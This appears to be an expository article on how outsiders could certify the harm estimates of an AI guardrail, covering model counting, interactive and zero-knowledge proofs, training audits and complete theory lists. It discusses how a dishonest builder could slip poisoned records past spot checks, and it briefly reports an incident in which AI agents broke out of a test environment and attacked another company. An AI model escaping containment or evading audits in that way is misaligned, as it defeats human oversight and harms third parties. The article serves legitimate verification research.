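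When counting a formula's solutions exactly is too slow, a program called ApproxMC can estimate the number by sampling. It adds random parity constraints, each requiring that an odd number, or an even number, of randomly chosen variables be true. Each constraint removes about half the solutions, so a formula with a million solutions has about 61 left after 14 constraints. If 61 remain, ApproxMC lists them and multiplies 61 by 2¹⁴ to get an estimate of 999,424. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

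Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, certified this method in two parts. They proved once, in Isabelle, that the method gives a good estimate with high probability. For each run, a checker confirms the listed solutions and uses SAT-style proofs to show that there are no others. With the default settings, each run needs nine such proofs. The checker accepted 1,018 of 1,202 certificates and ran out of time or memory on the rest. On average, it took 4.6 times as long as the counter.

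By default, ApproxMC guarantees an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. A posterior is a ratio of two counts, so it could be wrong by a factor of 3.24 even when both counts are within their limits, and the probability that both are could be as low as 60%. Users can ask for more accuracy, but the calculation takes longer. ApproxMC gives every solution equal weight, so a builder would have to represent the probabilities with extra variables. For example, three of the eight settings of three binary variables can stand for a probability of 3/8.

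The guarantee also depends on random bits from a trusted source. A builder who could choose the bits might try many sets until one gave a conveniently low count, so the outsider should supply them. Certification also improved ApproxMC. While preparing the certificates, Tan and colleagues found a bug in its SAT solver, a slight bias in how it drew random bits, and minor flaws in the published analysis.

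### Guaranteed limits for probabilistic programs

Scientists often write their models as probabilistic programs, which make random choices and keep only the runs that match the observed data. These programs can contain loops with no fixed length, so they can have infinitely many possible runs. A tool can still calculate bounds on the posterior by following some of the runs and assuming the worst about the others.

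Suppose a tool has followed runs that match the data and have a total probability of 3%, of which 0.06 percentage points come from runs that end in harm. Runs with a total probability of 0.1% remain unexplored. If these all match the data and are harmless, the posterior probability of harm is 0.06/3.1, or 1.9%. If they all match the data and end in harm, it is 0.16/3.1, or 5.2%. The true posterior must be between those figures, so a learned estimate of 0.8% would be wrong. The range is wide because the data are improbable, and dividing the unexplored 0.1% by 3.1% magnifies it about 32 times.

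Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, present GuBPI, a tool that calculates provably correct upper and lower limits on the posterior for a broad class of programs, including those with continuous variables. The limits converge to the exact posterior with more computation. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) describes a case where these limits revealed that Pyro, a common inference tool, had given wrong results for a program with a loop. GuBPI's guarantee rests on a proof about its method, so an outsider still has to trust that the software implements the method correctly.

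### Why some counts have no short certificate

Better software is unlikely to make all such calculations easy. Model counting is complete for a class of counting problems called #P ("sharp P"), so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Exact Bayesian inference is at least as hard. If a fair coin toss sets each of a formula's n variables, the number of solutions is 2ⁿ times the probability that the formula is true. A program that could quickly calculate any such probability could therefore quickly count the solutions of any formula.

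A certificate that takes centuries to find could still be short, but some counts probably have no short certificate. Unsatisfiable formulas have a count of zero, and *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) notes that they can all have short certificates only if NP equals coNP. The polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of increasingly hard problem classes built on NP, would then collapse to its first level, which few complexity theorists expect.

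Approximate counts face the same barrier. An estimate within a factor of 1.8 is 0 exactly when the formula has no solutions, so a certificate for an estimate of 0 would also prove the formula unsatisfiable. *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (2023) presents fairly small certificates for approximate counts, but the checker needs an oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly answers questions harder than satisfiability.

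These are results about the worst case. Many useful formulas do have certificates of a manageable size, as the 111 successes with CPOG show.

### Checking a count by asking questions

An outsider who accepts a tiny chance of error can get around the barrier by questioning the builder. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains how the sumcheck protocol lets the outsider check how many solutions any formula has in a reasonable time, even when there are too many assignments to try one by one.

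The protocol turns the formula into a polynomial. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, ¬x becomes 1 − x, and x ∧ y becomes xy. The formula a ∨ b becomes

f(a, b) = a + b − ab,

which is 1 for the three assignments that make the formula true and 0 for the other. The builder claims that the four values add up to 3. Adding four numbers is easy, but with 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰ of them.

The outsider instead asks for the sum of f(a, 0) and f(a, 1), which is a simpler polynomial in a alone. The honest answer is a + (a + 1 − a) = a + 1, and its values at a = 0 and a = 1 should add up to the claimed total. The outsider then picks a random number for a, say 7, and asks for f(7, b). The honest answer is 7 + b − 7b = 7 − 6b, and its values at b = 0 and b = 1 should add up to the value of the first answer at a = 7. Finally, the outsider picks a random number for b, say 10, and calculates f(7,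 10) without the builder's help.

The table compares an honest builder with one who falsely claims four solutions.

| Step | Honest claim: 3 | False claim: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's first answer | a + 1 | 2a + 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Its value at a = 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Builder's second answer | 7 − 6b | 7 + b |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
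| Its value at b = 10 | −53 | 17 |
| Outsider's own value of f(7, 10) | −53 | −53 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The dishonest builder passes the check on each sum by replacing one false claim with another. The honest first answer would add up to 3, so the builder has to send a different line, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. Unless the outsider happens to pick that point, the builder must lie again in the next round. The builder cannot lie about the last value, because the outsider calculates it alone.

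In practice, both sides keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, which stops the numbers from growing. With the prime 101, the builder in this example would escape detection with a probability of at most 2/101, about 2%. With 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability is less than one in 10¹⁸. The questions must be unpredictable, because a builder who knew that the outsider would choose 7 could send a false line that gives the right value at 7.

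A formula with 300 variables needs 300 rounds, one per variable. For a weighted count, both sides include the weights in the polynomial. The outsider has little work to do, but the builder may have a lot. In the textbook version, the builder goes through every assignment to produce the answers, which is infeasible for large formulas.

In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues reduced this work for solvers that use binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test a formula's variables in a fixed order. They found that the polynomials the builder has to send match intermediate steps that such a solver performs anyway. In their tool, blic, answering the outsider's questions took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams. The outsider's side of the protocol takes about 400 lines of code.

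The protocol can certify counts, but Couillard and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions about formulas with "for all" and "there exists". The largest example in one comparison was about a domino game:

| | blic | PGBDDQ, which writes a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve and certify | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Data sent to the outsider | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Time to check | 1 second | 86 to 91 minutes |

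PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, which accounts for part of the difference in time. In the main tests, blic had at most about a one in 800 million chance per run of getting a false answer accepted, and an outsider can lower that chance by repeating the questions. The method is limited by the diagrams, which often become too large for formulas with many variables.

Ordinary SAT solvers don't use such diagrams. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) calls the extra work for the prover the main obstacle to using interactive proofs with these solvers. It proposes a protocol in which that work grows only in proportion to the length of the solver's proof. The outsider must question two parties, and one of them must not let earlier questions influence its answers. The protocol certifies that a formula has no solutions, but it doesn't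 certify how many solutions a formula has.

A recording of such a conversation would not convince a second outsider, who could not know whether the builder had seen the questions in advance. Cryptographic methods can replace the live questions with a file that anyone can check, and builders can use similar methods to prove that they ran a particular network.

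## Can the training run or the trained network be certified?

A builder can already prove, without revealing the network, that a particular network produced a particular number, but such a proof doesn't show that the number is right. An outsider who relies on a learned estimate has other doubts too, which a builder might try to remove by certifying four claims.

| Claim | Doubt it would remove | Doubt that would remain |
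|---|---|---|
| This network produced this estimate | The builder invented the number or swapped the network | The network may be inaccurate |
| This network came from this data and training code | The builder used other data or methods | Training may have ended too early or gone badly |
| The network's average error on a test is below a stated value | The builder misreported the test | A much better network may exist, and rare queries may go wrong |
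| The network's estimates are close to the exact posterior | The network approximates Bayes' rule badly | The prior and the list of theories may be wrong |

### Proving which network produced a number

The builder first publishes a commitment to the network's weights, a short fingerprint that a hash function can produce. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find other weights with the same one. The builder can therefore keep the weights secret but cannot replace them unnoticed.

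When the network gives a DNA sequence a 0.8% probability of harm, the builder attaches a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the outsider that the committed weights produce 0.8% for that sequence, but reveals nothing else about the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual components of such a proof. The builder writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, which the sumcheck protocol can check because each entry of a matrix product is a sum. For functions that are hard to write as equations, such as softmax, the builder uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair in the calculation appears in a table. To avoid exchanging messages with the outsider, the builder derives the outsider's "random" questions from a hash of the answers so far, and so cannot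 know a question before fixing the answers that precede it.

A system called zkLLM can prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds, for an input of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Ordinary language models need a new pass for each token they write, so *DiFR* (2025) puts the proving time for a 2,000-token answer at about 18 days. A guardrail that outputs a single probability might need only one pass, which would make the proving time much more manageable.

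*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole answer at once instead of token by token. It handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small version of Gemma 3, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. These models have only 124 million and 270 million parameters.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) says its framework can support a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cautions that, as of 12 August, outsiders could neither rerun Attestable's tests nor review its security because the company had not said which proof system it used.

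Proofs of this kind make calibration records more useful. If the builder commits to the weights before the test and proves that every later estimate came from those weights, the outsider knows that the network in use is the one with the good record.

The proof usually covers a version of the network that calculates with whole numbers, so the builder has to use that version for real decisions too. The outsider also has to trust the checking program. Xia and colleagues report that a revised version of zkLLM's code still accepted a proof after someone changed only the values of the weights, because the code did not tie those values to the claim. They also warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one and still produce a valid proof.

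### Proving how the network was trained

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the builder first commits to the data and the initial weights, then proves that each training step followed the declared method. Each step runs the network on some data, calculates how each weight affected the loss, and adjusts the weights. Training repeats this many times, so proving it takes far more computation than proving one estimate.

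Early systems worked only for very small models. Kaizen, from 2024, handled an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the time for one pass or one training step, from several sources and on different hardware.

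| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate or token (zkLLM) | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | 327 seconds | 47 seconds |
| One full training step (Kaizen) | 10 million | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |

At 327 seconds a step, proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps one after another would take about 38 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step and combines the steps into one proof for the whole run, which a laptop can check in 0.18 seconds. But Bengio says the Scientist AI guarantee requires training from scratch, which a proof of fine-tuning wouldn't cover.

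Proving that a leading model was trained correctly from start to finish would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself, according to one estimate. For a one-month run, the same computers would need about 40,000 years to produce the proof.

If such proofs became practical, an outsider could confirm that the builder of a Scientist AI ran the training code it had shown them. The outsider still couldn't tell from the proof whether the builder had secretly trained a hundred networks and picked one for its effects.

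Commitments to the data can also support later audits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the builder proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. An auditor can then request the result of any calculation on the weights and data. For example, an outsider could learn how many records mention a certain virus without seeing the records.

### Training logs and spot checks

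Keeping a log takes much less computation. The builder saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. An auditor then reruns a few stretches of training and compares the results with the saved weights. The auditor needs access to the weights and data, so members of the public would have to trust the auditor.

Reruns also don't match exactly, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The auditor has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest builder may be able to hide small changes among them. Researchers can force the processors to give identical results. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%.

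Spot checks are good at finding widespread cheating but can miss small, targeted changes. If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the chance that a check of 4,605 random entries misses all the wrong ones is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the same check has less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. Suppose a builder adds false records about one family of viruses to 10 of a million training steps. An auditor who checks 1,000 random steps has about a 1% chance of noticing, even though those records could affect the estimates that matter most.

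A builder could also invent a consistent log for a run that never took place. To prevent this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that an auditor's device record the traffic between the computers during training. The builder would commit to intermediate results along the way and later prove in zero knowledge that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were done correctly. They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a first version could be ready in about three years. The proposal is still a research plan, and they list thirteen unsolved problems.

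Spot checks also work for single estimates. In the protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the builder commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals those along a path through the network. The outsider checks the revealed values in 12 milliseconds. This check might miss a false calculation, whereas zkLLM's much slower method is designed to cover the whole calculation.

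Another option is hardware that certifies which program it ran. This is fast, but the outsider has to trust the manufacturer.

### Why a perfect record doesn't show that training converged

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that even flawless data and a flawless training run do not guarantee a good network. Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss even though a very different set of weights would do better.

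Training can also stop too soon. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the network should multiply a measurement by 0.5 to get the posterior mean. Suppose training starts with a multiplier of 0 and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. After ten steps the multiplier is 0.446. A proof could confirm the data, all ten steps and the final value, but for a measurement of 4, the network would still underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of about 2.7.

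We can see the mistake only because we know the right multiplier is 0.5. A certified record of a real run could show that the loss had stopped falling, but not that it had reached the lowest possible value. To infer from the record that the network gives the exact posterior, the builder would need a theorem about how much training is enough. Neither the existing convergence theorems nor the Scientist AI argument gives a usable number of steps for a real problem, so no certified record would establish that a particular network is close enough to the posterior.

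### Proving a test result

A builder can prove how well the finished network performs without proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for this. The builder and an auditor first agree on a measure of error, and the builder commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test data, so the builder can't train the network to do well on that test. Finally, the builder proves the network's score without revealing the weights.

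For a 512-token test, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, not timings of a complete proof. At 131 seconds each, proving 1,000 such tests would take about 36 hours. Proving time doesn't depend on how long the network trained, so proving these tests takes far less computation than proving the training run.

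With a certificate, an outsider doesn't have to trust the builder's report of the score, but a certified score is no better at revealing rare harm than an honestly reported uncertified one. It also doesn't show how much better another network could have done.

### Is the network close to the best of its kind?

Goldwasser and colleagues address that problem with PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The builder proposes a rule from an agreed class of rules. With high probability, the outsider must not accept the rule unless

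error of the rule ≤ lowest error of any rule in the class + ε.

The outsider can estimate the rule's error by testing it on a number of random cases proportional to 1/ε², however complicated the class is. If the class is known to contain a perfect rule, the lowest error is 0 and this test is enough. Otherwise the outsider also needs to know the lowest error, because a rule that is wrong 15% of the time might be the best in its class or a very poor one. Finding the lowest error may mean considering infinitely many rules.

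The builder can help by supplying a certificate of loss, which is evidence that no rule in the class does much better. Suppose every DNA sequence has a score, and each rule in the class flags the sequences at or above some threshold. The builder proposes a threshold of 3, which is wrong for 30% of sequences, and points out two groups:

- 15% of all sequences are dangerous but score below 3.
- 15% of all sequences are harmless but score 3 or more.

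Any threshold of 3 or higher misses every dangerous sequence that scores below 3, and any lower threshold flags every harmless sequence that scores 3 or more, so the rule is wrong at least 15% of the time. The outsider can confirm the sizes of these two groups with a small random sample, and then knows that the builder's rule makes at most about twice as many mistakes as the best rule.

Some rules combine d separate thresholds, and their certificates list d pairs of groups. Goldwasser and colleagues found that an outsider can check all the pairs together with roughly √d samples, whereas learning such a rule takes roughly d. With 10,000 thresholds, that would be roughly 100 samples instead of 10,000. The check again guarantees that the rule's error is at most about twice the lowest possible.

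They also describe a protocol for a builder who can run experiments on chosen inputs and an outsider who has only random examples. The outsider asks the builder for the results of many experiments and secretly includes some whose results the outsider already knows. A builder who invents answers will probably get some of those wrong. The protocol works for a broad class of rules that includes decision trees, provided all inputs are equally likely.

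For other classes, checking saves almost no data. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class in which every rule answers "no" for exactly half of the inputs, though the right answer may be "yes" for all of them. The best rule is then the one whose "no" inputs occur least often. To check a proposed rule, the outsider has to find out which inputs are rare, and this takes about as much data as learning the rule from scratch.

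In most of these protocols, the builder has to answer each outsider's questions. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes certificates that a builder publishes once and anyone can check using their own data. The certificate lists the answer to every statistical query the training algorithm made on the data, such as the average direction in which to adjust the weights. If the algorithm makes k queries, each depending on earlier answers, the amount of data it needs to avoid overfitting grows roughly with √k. The outsider already has the full list, so the amount of data they need grows only with log k. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14.

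This saves data but not computing time, because the outsider has to go through the whole algorithm again. The certificate also shows only that the result is as good as one from an honest run on the outsider's own data. If the algorithm tends to get stuck at a poor solution, the certified result may be poor too.

A certificate of loss could supply the missing lower limit on a learned estimator's training loss. The builder could then show that the estimator's average error relative to the exact posterior was small. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved savings only for classes much simpler than a large neural network, and an estimator with a small average error could still have a large error on a rare query.

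### What can the weights prove?

To prove that every estimate is close to the exact posterior, the builder has to reason from the weights about all possible queries. This is straightforward for the network that multiplies the measurement by 0.45. Its mean is off by 0.05 times the measurement, so for measurements between −4 and 4 the error is at most 0.2. When the exact posterior has a formula, a neural network verifier might be able to prove such a limit for a small network, but larger networks need shorter arguments than the verifier's.

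Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such arguments by studying how a network's weights produce its behaviour. They used tiny single-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) whose task was to return the largest of several numbers.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This is manageable for four integers between 0 and 63, which give about 17 million inputs, but not for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which give about 10⁴⁷.

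A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works, for example that it finds the largest number and copies it to the output. A program takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a lower limit on the network's accuracy. It assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a bad explanation can weaken the limit but never make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to grade explanations and cites later work on it by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

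Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 contributions to an output, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof has to allow for a total as large as 1. If the contributions are unrelated and average zero, the total will usually be no more than about 0.1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost certainly correct, but the proof fails.

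Accuracy is also easier to define for this task, because anyone can check which number is largest. For a guardrail, the proof would have to compare the network with an exact posterior that nobody can calculate.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center has proposed heuristic arguments for cases where proofs are infeasible. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) builds on the common habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason not to. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess of its value. The expression could be the probability that a guardrail's estimate is less than half the exact posterior probability of harm. Unlike a proof, the estimator could assume that the 100 small contributions mostly cancel out.

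The disadvantage is that a new argument can overturn the result. Suppose two parts of a guardrail each miss 1% of dangerous sequences. Without further information, the estimated chance that both miss the same sequence is 0.01%. If someone then shows that both have trouble with the same family of viruses, the estimate might rise 50-fold, to 0.5%. A valid proof stays valid whatever new information appears. With a heuristic argument, the outsider also has to worry about what the builder left out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* includes examples in which selectively chosen arguments keep the estimates from becoming reasonable in any finite time.

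*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), also from the Alignment Research Center, still describes the estimator as a hypothetical algorithm. It proposes that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If an estimator could predict that its estimates of harm were usually 20% too low, for instance, it should already have raised them. The researchers tried to make this requirement precise, but in two test problems they found obstacles to building an accurate estimator. An outsider who received a heuristic argument today would therefore have no standard program to run on it, unlike someone who received a proof certificate.

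## What would a certified posterior-based harm bound need?

A certified posterior-based harm bound would need a proof that no plausible theory is missing from the calculation. An outsider can check the rest by redoing the arithmetic, at least for theories that somebody has written down in full. The proof is the hard part, because showing that an action is safe requires much more than showing that it is dangerous.

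### One theory is enough to show danger

A theory counts as plausible here if its weight, prior × likelihood, is at least some fixed threshold. A builder can show that a DNA sequence is dangerous under a plausible theory by exhibiting that theory. In the example with three theories, the highly toxic one has a prior of 0.15, a likelihood of 0.001 and a 30% probability of harm. An outsider can recompute these numbers, which proves the claim if the weight of 0.00015 reaches the threshold. To show that the sequence is safe, the builder has to prove that every theory predicting serious harm falls below the threshold, including theories nobody has thought of. This argument and the completeness test below follow from the definitions and do not come from a published source.

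A theory's place in the credible set depends on how much weight the theories ranked above it have, so an unlisted theory with more weight could push the exhibited one out. But until somebody exhibits such a theory, a cautious outsider can keep counting the one already exhibited.

Logicians describe this asymmetry more generally. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) use Σ₁ for the claim that some example passes a check and Π₁ for the claim that none does. As with a SAT solver's two answers, one passing example settles the first claim, but no finite list of failing examples settles the second. They apply this distinction to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

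Kang and Kim also prove that if no program can answer a question correctly in every case, then any search with a computable limit on its attempts will miss existing examples in infinitely many cases, however good the network that proposes the attempts. So a network's failure to find a dangerous theory does not prove that none exists.

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) divides a guardrail's work in a similar way. The guardrail looks for a theory whose joint posterior probability with harm exceeds a threshold, and rejects the action if it finds one. If it finds none, the outsider's confidence depends on how good the search was. Bengio thinks it would be even better for a neural network to write a mathematical proof that no such theory exists. Such a proof would bound the risk from each theory separately, but small risks can add up. If 1,000 theories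 each had a 0.05% joint probability with harm, the total probability of harm would be 50%, though none would exceed a threshold of 0.1%.

### A completeness test

The three DNA theories have a total prior of 0.95. The other 0.05 belongs to unlisted theories, which the original calculation set aside. Suppose the builder can prove that no unlisted theory gives the observed data a probability above 0.004. The outsider can then compare two numbers:

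- The unlisted theories have a total weight of at most 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002.
- The inert theory has the largest weight, 0.005. With α = 0.05, any other theory needs a weight of at least 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 to enter the credible set.

No unlisted theory can enter the credible set, even if one theory has all of the unlisted prior. The unlisted theories also can't change which listed theories are in the set. The mildly toxic theory stays in because it outweighs all the unlisted ones. The highly toxic theory was already out, and more theories above it could only reduce its share of the running total. The credible set is therefore complete, and the outsider can accept 2% as the correct result of the rule.

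The same proof gives a range for the average probability of harm. In the listed theories, harm has a weight of 0.000074 out of a total of 0.00635. If the unlisted theories have their full weight of 0.0002 and predict no harm, the average is 0.000074/0.00655, or 1.1%. If they all predict certain harm, the average is 0.000274/0.00655, or 4.2%. An outsider with a limit of 3% could accept the sequence under the credible-set rule but not under the average.

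Without the proof, the builder knows only that no likelihood exceeds 1. The unlisted theories could then have a weight of 0.05, ten times that of the inert theory. One of them could rank first in the credible set and predict that harm is certain, so the certificate fails. The average probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 89%.

The test also catches the error where a network missed the mildly toxic theory and the bound fell to 0.1% as a result. Without that theory on the list, the unlisted prior would be 0.35, and the limit on the unlisted weight would rise to 0.35 × 0.004 = 0.0014. This is far above 0.00025, so the outsider would get no bound instead of a false one.

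### Why the likelihood limit is hard to prove

For a narrow class of theories, the proof can take one line. Suppose the data come from nine cell cultures, three of which died, and every unlisted theory says that each culture died independently with the same probability θ. The probability of the observed pattern is θ³(1 − θ)⁶, which is highest at θ = 1/3, where it is 0.0033. This calculation covers infinitely many theories, one for each value of θ, and all of them stay below 0.004. (The inert theory could reach 0.010 by predicting that older cultures are more likely to die.)

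Now suppose a theory may also name the cultures that will die. If cultures 2, 5 and 9 died, the theory that exactly those three would die has a likelihood of 1. A rich class of theories always contains some that repeat the data, so the proof has to use their priors as well as their likelihoods.

A prior that halves with each extra bit, as in Scientist AI, makes this possible in principle. Suppose the best known theory is 100 bits long, with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Its weight is the product, 2⁻³⁰⁰. With α = 0.05, any theory longer than 304 bits has too little weight to enter the credible set, even if it fits the data perfectly. That leaves a finite number of theories to examine, but there could be about 2³⁰⁴ that are 304 bits long, far too many to check one by one. Each extra bit that the best theory needs to describe the data doubles this number.

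If the theories are programs, some may run forever without producing a probability, and Turing proved that no method can recognise every such program. The builder could set a time limit for all theories, but this might exclude the true theory.

The proof therefore has to rule out whole families of theories at once, as a branch-and-bound search does. The search splits the class into families and calculates an upper limit on the weight of any theory in each. If the limit is below the threshold, it discards the family; otherwise it splits the family again. A certificate can record the splits and limits, much as Marabou's proof trees do for neural networks. The calculation with θ gives one such limit. For general programs, useful limits are hard to find, because changing one character can change all of a program's predictions.

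Even a network that always proposed the right theories would not supply the proof. *CASP* (2026) makes this point about optimisation problems. An algorithm given the best solution can output it, but if there were always a short proof that no better solution exists, NP would equal coNP.

### Complete lists for simpler theories

Researchers have produced complete lists for some simpler classes, such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. With 14 variables there are more than 10³⁶ possible networks. *Learning All Credible Bayesian Network Structures for Model Averaging* (Liao, Sharma et al., 2020) describes a program designed to find every network that scores within a chosen factor of the best one. If all networks have the same prior, a list complete to a factor of 20 contains the whole credible set for α = 0.05, because every network in that set has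 at least a twentieth of the top network's weight.

The program uses proven rules to exclude networks. For example, if adding an influence on a variable makes the score worse by more than the permitted margin, no network with that combination of influences can be on the list. For almost all datasets, such rules removed more than 95% of the possible combinations. The table shows how many networks remained in five cases.

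| Dataset | Variables | Records | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 20 | Within a factor of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 14 | 178 | 308 | 3,449 | 26,197 |
| Letter recognition | 17 | 20,000 | out of time | out of time | out of time |
| Patient monitoring | 37 | 1,000 | 1,508 | 123,352 | 150,000 (cap) |
| Barley | 48 | 1,000 | 182 | 364 | 1,274 |
| Lung cancer | 57 | 32 | 150,000 (cap) | 150,000 (cap) | 150,000 (cap) |

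The program stopped collecting at 150,000 networks, so a list that reached the cap may be incomplete. Liao and colleagues found that lists tend to be longer when data are scarce, because many networks then fit about equally well. Data on a new virus would probably resemble the lung cancer data, with many variables and few cases.

These results use a score that only approximates the Bayesian weights, and an outsider would have to trust the program. However, *The Refutation Gap* (2026) notes that mixed-integer programming, the general method behind Liao and colleagues' program, has a certificate format that others can check independently. For optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables, a formally verified checker can confirm the arguments a solver used to discard parts of the search. Certifying a complete list of Bayesian networks therefore looks feasible, although somebody would have to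 formalise the rules for excluding networks.

The Rashomon set, a similar concept in machine learning, contains every model whose loss is close to the lowest possible. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a branch-and-bound method that certifies a complete set for models with few variables. If the user caps the set at N models and more than N qualify, the method certifies only the best N.

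Faster methods give up completeness. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) regularly recovered almost all near-optimal decision trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods. *ArborEnum* (2026) could list the trees exactly for many datasets but used approximations for harder ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that such shortcuts don't certify that every near-optimal tree has been found. A harm bound needs all of them, because a missing tree might be the only one that predicts harm.

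### What the certificate could contain

A complete certificate for a posterior-based harm bound could have six parts.

| Part | What the outsider checks | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The rule gives every theory in the class a prior, and the priors add up to no more than 1 | A short proof |
| Data | The records are the ones the builder committed to | A cryptographic fingerprint |
| Theories | Each listed theory is a complete, runnable model | Reading and running the models |
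| Likelihoods | Each theory gives the data the stated probability | Exact arithmetic or a certified count |
| Completeness | No unlisted theory has enough weight to matter | A branch-and-bound proof |
| Harm | Each theory in the credible set gives the action at most the stated probability of harm | A fixed-point certificate |

For the DNA example, all this could fit on a page or two. It would prove that the 2% follows from the prior and the data, but not that the class contains the true theory.

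Even if the class contains the true theory, the guarantee depends on that theory's prior. The harm-bound theorem requires δ, the permitted chance of failure, to be greater than α divided by this prior. If the true theory is unlisted, its prior is at most 0.05. With α = 0.05, δ would have to be greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The completeness proof would still be valid, but it shows only that the unlisted theories have little weight given these data, and unlucky data can give the true theory little weight.

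Bengio argues that a theory from the scientific literature need not have an extremely small prior, because a reference to the paper is enough to describe it. Picking out one of 100 million papers takes about 27 bits, so such a theory could have a prior of roughly one in 100 million, instead of the 10⁻³⁰ that 100 extra bits would give it. Bengio also argues that a system that had absorbed all this literature could miss only theories that people have missed too. But the theory that matters for a newly designed pathogen may well be one that people have missed.

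The certificate also can't show that the data are sound. A checker can use a fingerprint to detect whether the builder changed the records later, but not whether the cell cultures were contaminated.

### How much assurance would it give?

Dalrymple and colleagues' graded list of verifiers shows how far such a certificate would go beyond a learned estimate.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
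| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | The same kind of search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | Eventual full coverage, with a search guided by internal states |
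| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | A sound upper limit with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

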